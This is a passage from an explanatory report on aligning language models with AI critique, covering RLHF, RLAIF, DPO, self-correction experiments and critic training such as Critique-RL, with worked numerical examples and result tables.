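# Aligning language models with AI critique: which methods work at which model size and for which tasks

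## What is an AI critique loop, and what counts as efficient alignment?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but a pretrained model does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment means making the model behave as its users and developers intend, and much of it happens in a second round of training. At first, people supplied the material for this round by writing sample answers and comparing the model's own attempts.

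In an AI critique loop, a language model does some of the judging that people would otherwise do. It compares or criticises answers, and developers use its output to revise those answers or to train a model further. The critic may be stronger or weaker than the model being trained, or it may be that same model. AI judgement costs far less than human judgement, but whether it is good enough depends on the task and the size of the model being trained.

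### From sample answers to reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the training procedure that later methods copy or simplify. They used it at OpenAI to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. A question from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can illustrate each step: "How can I improve my sleep quality?" A pretrained model might answer it or continue with more questions in the style of a web forum.

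Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Someone writes a decent answer, such as advice to keep a regular bedtime, have no coffee after lunch and darken the bedroom. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that answer, word by word, when given the question. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts. SFT gives the model an answer to imitate but doesn't show which other answers would be worse, or by how much.

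That information comes from preference pairs. Suppose the model produces two answers to the sleep question, the short one above and a longer plan with steps for tonight, daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. A judge picks the longer one, so it becomes the chosen answer and the short one becomes the rejected answer. The judge doesn't have to write anything, which makes the work much easier for a person. Ouyang and colleagues sped it up further by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

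A reward model, trained on such pairs, is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number as a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the long sleep plan scores 1.5 and the short answer 0.5, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the plan is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

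In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers to the sleep question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, a penalty is subtracted from the score when the model drifts from its SFT version. Without the penalty, the model can start producing kinds of text for which the scores are unreliable, or repeat a single high-scoring answer.

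The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people judge the pairs, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's critiques and preferences. RLAIF is the broader term, and Lambert explains that Constitutional AI was the example that started the field.

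Replacing human judges with an AI judge changes the kind of errors in the labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues asked one judge model for 32 verdicts on each pair of answers, and on helpfulness an average of 91.9% of the verdicts matched the majority. The first figure compares several people and the second repeats a single model, so they measure different things, but they show why AI labels look so clean. A judge model that overrates long bulleted plans will do so nearly every time, so collecting more labels from it will not average the error away.

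### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is awkward to run, since it needs a separate reward model and constant sampling of new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under the drift penalty is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solved for the reward, this gives

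$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt $x$. Two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), for one pair:

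$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\bigr), \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, normally the SFT model. $h_w$ compares the chosen answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $h_l$ does the same for the rejected answer. Both are called log-ratios because a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default.

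In the sleep example with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training raises the log-ratio of the chosen plan by 2 and lowers that of the rejected short answer by 3, the plan becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the short answer about a twentieth as probable. The input to $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would reduce the loss to 0.079. The pair would then have almost no further effect on the model, which is how a larger $\beta$ keeps the model near its reference.

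Each pair's influence on the model also changes during training. It is proportional to $\sigma$ applied to the difference in implied reward, rejected answer minus chosen answer, so in the example it drops from 0.5 to 0.38 as the model gets the order right. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, and on summaries of forum posts the model ended up repeating single words.

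The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-ratio fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, the loss would be the same 0.474, even though both answers had become less likely. The loss also doesn't depend on who chose the preferred answer. When a stronger model does the choosing, the method is called distilled DPO, and many researchers count it as a form of RLAIF even though it involves no reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

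### Student, teacher, critic and evaluator

The same language model can fill several roles in one experiment. The student is the model being trained. A teacher supplies answers, or word probabilities, for the student to learn from, so it would write the sleep plan. A critic judges answers or writes criticism during training or revision, so it would pick the better of two sleep plans. An evaluator scores the finished student. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the last three roles because experiments that blur them are easy to misread. If a student improves after a strong critic is added, the critic's judgement may be the cause, or the earlier teacher may have been weak.

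It matters whether the critic and the evaluator are the same model. Sharma and colleagues used one model for both, with the same instructions, so that the test would match the preferences the student had trained on. A higher score then means that the student better matches that model's preferences, which doesn't necessarily make it more useful to a person. Banerjee and colleagues used a separate model for each role. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations and answers, a 32-billion-parameter model judged the pairs, and a third model, gpt-oss-20b, evaluated the students. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the evaluator agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reassuring, though the sample is small and both annotators had helped write the study.

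### Who criticises, and what the criticism becomes

Critique loops differ in which model acts as the critic. A student that criticises itself needs no second model, but it can only report faults it is able to detect. A stronger model can detect more, but the most capable students have no stronger model to use. Weaker models cost less to run and are always available, but it is an open question what a strong student can learn from them. The remaining option is to train a model specifically as a critic, which requires an extra training run before the loop can start.

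Critique loops also differ in how they use the criticism. One option is to have the student revise its answer. If the critic points out that the sleep plan never mentions caffeine, the student rewrites the plan, and the new version becomes SFT data. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early loop of this kind with human critics. The model drafts several revisions based on a written comment, a scoring function selects the one that best incorporates the comment, and a model trains on the selected revisions. Given feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time at 175 billion parameters, 8.7% at about 6.7 billion, and about 1% at the two smallest sizes. These are old models and the task is narrow, but the result suggests that a loop can fail because the student cannot act on good criticism.

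The criticism can also become a preference label, which records only that one plan is better than the other. The label leaves out the critic's reasons, but the student no longer has to understand a comment. A third option is a score, which the critic can produce by checking each criterion in a written rubric. On checkable tasks, such as much of mathematics and code, a program can produce the score by testing the answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These tasks don't need a critic to judge the answer, so a critique loop is only worth using there if it adds something else.

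### Counting the cost

Efficiency means the alignment gained per unit of human labour, critic computation and training computation, and any abilities the student loses count against it. These quantities have no common unit, so a fair comparison either holds the labour, computation and lost abilities equal and compares the alignment gained, or holds the gain equal and compares the rest.

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second) and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining. The effect was large, with labellers preferring the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on several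 public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reversed much of the decline, but not all of it.

Critique loops save the most on human labour. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, and that of a synthetic pair at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. A thousand dollars buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. When they trained student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at each budget where they used both. The human price is an estimate based on one earlier project's payments to crowdworkers, and neither figure includes the computation for training the student. The price per pair also excludes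 the work of writing the critic's instructions and checking its verdicts, which someone must still do.

The critic's computation is easy to overlook. Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model can need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read the question and both answers before it can give a verdict. A person, by contrast, usually finds it easier to compare two sleep plans than to write one. If a strong model is going to process every prompt anyway, having it write the answer may use less computation than having it judge two.

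### Size and task

Small models have up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), medium ones about 10 to 100 billion, and large ones more than that. Llama 3.1 at 405 billion and DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion are large. Labels in older papers can mislead because a model with 52 billion parameters was considered large in 2022 but is medium on this scale. Models of similar size can also perform very differently. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, Qwen-2.5-7B beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before any preference training, while two other models of about its size scored close to zero.

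"Aligned" also needs to be split into separate goals, because the same training run can improve a model in one respect and have no effect, or do harm, in another. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT that labellers liked so much was slightly less truthful on the TruthfulQA test than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. The InstructGPT models produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that instruction. The goals can also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

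Even the sleep question can be divided into these kinds of task. Helpful conversation depends on whether the plan is clear and suits the person who asked, which almost any reader can judge. Truthfulness depends on whether caffeine lingers as long as the answer claims, which a fluent critic can get wrong as easily as the student. A request for a dangerous dose of sleeping pills tests harmlessness. Finding the right bedtime for a user who wants eight hours of sleep and has to be up at half past six is a checkable task. A user who has a heart condition and takes three prescription drugs needs expert advice, which no program can mark and an ordinary labeller is not qualified to judge. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to assess.

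## When can a model find and fix the faults in its own answers?

In the simplest critique loop, a model answers a question, reviews its own answer and writes a new one, with no second model or extra training. The revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so the loop raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If the review fixes 30% of the 40 wrong answers, the model gains 12. If it also spoils 10% of the 60 right answers, the model loses 6 and ends with 66. If the review fixes only 10% of the wrong answers, the model gains 4, still loses 6, and ends with 58. In general, let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The review raises accuracy only if

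$$(1-a)\,f > a\,s.$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, reviewing them raises its score only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 1.5 times the share of right answers it spoils. With 90 right, the ratio has to be more than 9. A model that is already good at a task therefore has little to gain from a review and a lot to lose, unless it almost never changes a right answer, which requires it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

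### Judging answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models judge their own answers separately from how well they rewrite them. The models wrote many answers to each question, scored every answer, and discarded those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Take the user from the earlier example who wants eight hours of sleep before getting up at half past six. Suppose a model answers "half past ten" in 60 of 100 attempts and gives a wrong time in the other 40. If it keeps 48 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 48 of the remaining 68 are right, or 70.6%, and the gap is 10.6 percentage points. If it keeps 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy stays at 60% and the gap is zero. For a single question, the gap can be written as

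$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is 1 for an answer the model keeps and 0 for one it discards. The gap is positive only when the model's verdicts correlate with correctness among the answers that the model itself writes. Being a good judge of other people's mistakes is not enough.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the bedtime example that is 10.6 out of a possible 40 points, or about 26%. They tested pretrained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with 128 answers per question. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score out of 10, the relative gap tended to grow with pretraining computation. In the Llama-2 family it was 0.4% at 7 billion parameters, 1.8% at 13 billion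 and 12.2% at 70 billion. In the Qwen-1.5 family it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. The absolute gains were modest even for the largest models, at 3.4 points for Llama-2 and 2.5 for Qwen-1.5.

Whether filtering helps also depends on how the model gives its verdict. When Song and colleagues used the probability of the single word "Correct" as the score, filtering lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 by as much as 5.6 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, filtering raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

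The task mattered at least as much as model size. On the factual questions of Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% for the largest, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. Judging an answer to these questions takes the same knowledge as producing it. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only a few models of 70 to 72 billion parameters gained anything noticeable, even though a solution is much easier to check than to find. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

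A model can train repeatedly on the answers it keeps, but the benefit soon runs out. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, probably because the models settled on wrong answers that they had accepted as correct. This loss of variety did not occur when Song and colleagues filtered the answers with the answer key instead.

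All these models had only been pretrained. In smaller tests on models already tuned to follow instructions, Llama-2 still showed the pattern with size, but Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 did not. Pretraining computation therefore does not reliably predict how well a finished chat model can judge its own answers.

### Naming the fault and repairing it

To revise its own answers, a model must find the particular fault and then repair it, whereas filtering only requires a verdict on each answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied these steps in five OpenAI models of increasing capability. The models summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, then criticised and revised their summaries. All five had been trained on critiques and revisions written by people, which gave them an advantage over a model that is only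 told to criticise itself. An InstructGPT model without that training also wrote useful critiques, though less often.

Labellers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries faultless, compared with more than 30% of the strongest model's. The remaining faults in the strongest model's summaries were harder to spot, but its critiques of its own summaries were still helpful more often than the weakest model's were. The larger models also improved their summaries by revising them, while the smallest gained little or nothing. In the main test, a model could keep its original if it rated the revision as more likely to be flawed. When Saunders and colleagues removed that option, the small models did very badly, which suggests that their revisions often made summaries worse and that the option had hidden this. The researchers ranked the models by validation loss after fine-tuning instead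 of parameter count, so their results don't show at what size revision begins to work.

Revising a summary with a written critique beat revising it without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best did about as well, using roughly the same amount of computation.

Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities: writing an answer, judging whether it has a flaw, and stating the flaw. They let each model pick the better of two answers, first using its own estimate that an answer was flawed, then using the severity of the flaws in its critiques, as confirmed by a person. On summaries, models picked better answers using the estimate than using the critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques worked better. For summaries,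 a model's estimate can therefore contain information that its critiques leave out. Some of that information may have little to do with flaws, since a model could recognise the style of a labeller whose answers tend to be weak.

### Revising a chain of reasoning

In 2023 many researchers were optimistic about self-correction, partly because several papers had reported large gains on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of those gains came from using the answer key. In the earlier experiments, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped the review once the answer was right. The model therefore never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, which made the spoil rate zero, and a user without the answer key can't guarantee that.

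Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions on everyday knowledge. The last column gives the results when the answer key was used to stop the review.

| Model | Test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With answer key |
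|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
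| Llama-2-70B-chat | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, every model lost accuracy on both tests. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions from each test, so GPT-4-Turbo's drop of two or three points could be chance, but Llama-2's much larger drop could not. GPT-4's result on GSM8K shows how hard it is for a strong model to fix more answers than it spoils. It started with 191 right answers and nine wrong, so spoiling ten right answers would outweigh fixing all nine wrong ones.

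With the answer key, GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points on CommonSenseQA, but most of that gain could come from guessing rather than finding faults. Someone who crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half the wrong answers in two tries, for a gain of 12.1 points.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time on GSM8K, and when it switched, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It switched far more often on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to sound relevant, perhaps because a request to look for problems pushes the model towards another option. The drop in accuracy varied with the wording of the request, especially for Llama-2, but none of the three wordings they tried improved accuracy.

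In one popular method, several copies of a model debate their answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses in total reached 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine independent answers made better use of the same number of responses, reaching 88.2%.

Another apparent success of self-correction came from a weak first prompt. In a constrained-writing task, the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Any test of self-critique should therefore give the model the same information before its first answer as during the review.

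*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that models can correct their own answers without outside feedback, and it uses some of the same tests. Any such claim still needs the controls for the answer key, the number of responses and the first prompt.

### Small models need a better judge

Even Llama-2-70B, a medium model, did badly. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, the latter just above this report's limit for small models. They divided self-correction between a verifier, which decides which answers need revising, and a refiner, which criticises and rewrites them. Either part can be replaced while the other stays the same.

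With prompting alone, Gemma-7B got 36.3% of GSM8K problems right both before and after self-correction. The verifier was part of the problem, but the models also struggled to revise wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used the answer key to send all the wrong answers, and only those, for revision. This removed the risk of spoiling right answers, but the untrained Gemma fixed only 2.1% of the wrong ones and the untrained LLaMA 4.0%. Similarly, the smallest models in the early GPT-3 experiment on removing offensive words could hardly act on good criticism.

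Fine-tuning the refiners on critiques that the same models had written, with correct solutions as hints, raised the fix rates to 17.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for LLaMA. After that the verifier set the limit. The results for Gemma on GSM8K, from a starting point of 36.3%, were:

- 36.7% when a fine-tuned copy of Gemma acted as the verifier
- 42.5% when GPT-4 did
- 47.4% when the answer key did

Self-correction needs a good verifier, and an outside model isn't always one. In another experiment, with a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, using GPT-3.5 as the verifier cut accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%. The model's own verifier left accuracy almost unchanged, at 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues had tuned that verifier's confidence threshold on separate questions to maximize accuracy, which probably explains why it did so little harm. An unreliable verifier does less harm when it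 seldom intervenes, but it also corrects few mistakes.

A small model may gain more from voting among several answers than from revising one. Zhang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-13B write ten solutions to each GSM8K problem and used its own verifier to weight a vote among them. The vote raised accuracy from 37.2% to 44.3%, while revising a single solution raised it to 37.5%. The vote took 4.5 times as long as a single answer, and revision took 1.3 times as long. Revising doubtful solutions before the vote added another 1.7 points.

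### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and may check and change it as they go. Asking such a model to review its answer therefore tests whether another review adds anything to any checking it has already done.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark covering everyday reasoning, mathematics and code. It reports that self-correction can improve accuracy, particularly on complex reasoning, a more favourable result than Huang and colleagues found. But the benchmark includes methods that use outside feedback or fine-tuning, so the improvement isn't evidence that models can correct themselves without either. Reasoning models gained little from the added methods and took much longer. One likely reason for the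 small gain is that they already catch the easy errors in their first pass.

Stronger models may also have a lower fix rate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises work by Li (2026), who separated detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, because the stronger models' errors were deeper. If this holds widely, the condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, because they give fewer wrong answers and can fix a smaller share of them. It can't hold for all weaker models, though, since the small models of Zhang and colleagues fixed almost none of their mathematical errors.

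Researchers have also begun to report how often models keep right answers and how often they correct wrong ones, instead of a single change in accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats these as different abilities and includes reasoning models in its tests. It shows how another revision affects those models, but its design can't show whether reasoning training caused the result. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) compares tasks and lists wavering between answers and sensitivity to prompt wording among the known risks. Together with CorrectBench, these papers replace the blanket claim that models can't correct their reasoning with the question of which models can do so on which tasks, but researchers still need to measure how many right answers a review spoils.

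*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to produce solutions became little better at checking their own solutions, and in some cases became worse, while training on verification helped considerably.

Outside mathematics and code, right and wrong are less clear-cut, and a small edit can improve an answer without risking the whole answer. Ho and Fan (2025), in *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement*, tested this on 930 questions about honesty and helpfulness, many of which ask for something a language model can't do or can't know. Ten models, ranging from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, each wrote an answer using an existing three-step prompting method, then criticised it and made minimal edits. All ten improved, by 1.4% to 4.3% over the three-step method alone.

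These gains are small, and GPT-4o was both the evaluator and one of the models tested. The critique prompt also covered explanation, guidance and the proposed solution, nearly the same three criteria that the evaluator used. As in the constrained-writing task, some of the gain may come from telling the model what counts as a good answer. Developers who can write the criteria down can still use this method, though putting them in the first prompt might take less computation.

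### Why a model misses its own errors

Some errors are slips, which the model would avoid on most other attempts. For example, it might add eight hours to the wrong bedtime. The model can catch a slip by checking its answer again because it already knows enough to correct the mistake.

Other errors come from missing or false knowledge. Suppose a model learned in training that caffeine wears off within two hours, which is false. It writes a sleep plan that allows coffee at eight in the evening. When it reviews the plan, it draws on the same parameters, so it misses the error. If the prompt insists that it find a problem, it will have to pick something else, perhaps sound advice. The fix rate for this error is close to zero, and the pressure to criticise raises the spoil rate. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use feedback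 in words, likewise concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models, and that internal feedback can't reveal what the model doesn't know.

Asking the same model again, or telling it to act as a strict reviewer, changes the prompt but adds no knowledge. A different model can help to the extent that it makes different errors. Song and colleagues found that the gap grows when a more capable model does the judging and shrinks when a more capable model does the writing, because a better writer's errors are harder to detect. A weaker model may therefore give a stronger one no useful feedback.

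Outside information can tell the model whether its answer is wrong. The answer key in the experiments of Huang and colleagues does this, and so does running code against tests. Knowing whether the answer is wrong keeps the model from changing right answers. It also leads to a fix if the model can find another answer by itself, as GPT-4 sometimes could and Gemma-7B almost never could in mathematics. Outside information can also supply what the answer lacks. For example, a search result with the correct figure for caffeine lets the model fix an error that it could not have found through reflection.

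The model still has to interpret a tool's feedback. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may get an accurate error report and attribute the error to the wrong part of its answer. Tools also take time to run, need infrastructure, and only work where there is something reliable to check against.

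## Does training a critic help, and on which tasks?

Zhang and colleagues taught small models to correct wrong answers, but the models were then limited by their ability to tell which answers were wrong. The obvious remedy is to train a critic. In mathematics, this adds several points of accuracy over using a critic that was not trained to critique, though the gain is smaller when the student model is large or already reasons well. It is much less clear whether training a critic beats ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers with the same amount of computation.

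### How to score a critique

A critic is usually trained with SFT on sample critiques, then with reinforcement learning that rewards its better critiques. Suppose the user from the earlier example wants eight hours of sleep before half past six, and the student answers "half past nine". The correct answer is half past ten. The critic writes that the student's answer is wrong and that the student should count back from half past six. A verdict reward checks only whether the critic judged the answer correctly, so the critique gets 1 point. A revision reward gives the critique 1 point if the student's next answer is half past ten.

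The verdict reward takes little compute because the student doesn't have to write anything more. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses it to train a critic for coding agents, which edit software over many steps. The critic gets +1 when its yes-or-no verdict matches the unit test result, and −1 otherwise. But a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, and this reward doesn't measure the quality of its advice. The revision reward does, but it also depends on the student, since a good critique gets no reward if the student can't act on it.

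### Critique-RL

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried the revision reward first and found that it produced poor critics. The student and the critic both started from Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters each. Through SFT, the student learned to solve problems and revise its solutions, and the critic learned from 6,000 sample critiques, none from a stronger model. After that, only the critic was trained.

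A made-up case shows how the revision reward can go wrong. Suppose the critic is unsure about an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. If it approves, the student keeps the answer. If it objects, the student fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time. Approving leads to a right answer with probability 0.5, and objecting with probability 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4. The critic gets a higher expected reward by approving, whatever it could have found out about the answer. Subtracting the first answer's score from the reward doesn't help, because the critic can't change that score.

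Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right. In the same case, approving earns 0.1 and objecting earns 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, so the critic should object. The training runs matched both calculations. With the plain revision reward, the critic spoiled fewer right answers but hardly fixed more wrong ones. With the larger reward for fixes, it fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. In each run, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

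Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages:

1. The critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the student's first answer matches the answer key. In the made-up case both verdicts earn 0.5 on average, so the critic can only do better by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. The revision reward comes in, and the verdict reward stays. The critic also pays a penalty for drifting from its stage-one version.

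The reward in the second stage is

$$R = r_{\text{revised}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2 D,$$

where $r_{\text{revised}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict was right, $D$ measures the drift, and the two $\beta$s are weights. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, on the competition problems of MATH, and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The column for the revision reward alone is CTRL, the stronger of two earlier methods of that kind.

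| Student and critic | Test | No critic | Critic with SFT only | Revision reward alone | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | MATH | 36.9 | 44.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 66.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| 3B | AQuA | 50.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 56.7 |
| 7B | MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| 7B | AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

On AQuA, the critic trained only with SFT made the students worse, as self-review did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The gap between CTRL and Critique-RL partly reflects different training algorithms, but Xi and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by removing parts of Critique-RL. On MATH with the 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage, and to 47.3% when they removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage. So the verdict reward adds only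 about one percentage point of accuracy.

A trained 7-billion-parameter critic could also help a student ten times its size a little. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the student, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, a gain of about six problems. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance, it rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. A critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added almost nothing on either benchmark.

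On TheoremQA, Critique-RL raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 21.6% to 30.4%, but a critic trained with supervised fine-tuning raised it almost as much, to 29.8%. That critic's verdicts were right only 24% of the time, so most of the gain can't have come from good judgement. Much of it may have come from giving the model a second attempt at the question, whatever the critique said.

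Summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A 7-billion-parameter student's summaries of news articles scored 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with one trained using Critique-RL. They also used the reward model to train the critic, so the gain shows only that the critic learned that model's preferences.

### Gains by task

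*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by how often a judge prefers the resulting revisions to the original answer, and compares five kinds of task. Suppose a critic says that a sleep plan never mentions caffeine. The student model drafts five revisions, and a 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each with the original plan twice, once in each order. If seven of the ten verdicts favour the revision, one is a tie and two favour the original, the tie counts as half and the critique's utility is (7 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

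The training rule starts from the same result as DPO. For a critique $c$ with utility $U(c)$, the trained critic $p_\theta$ should satisfy

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(c)}{p(c)} = \frac{U(c)}{\beta} - \log Z,$$

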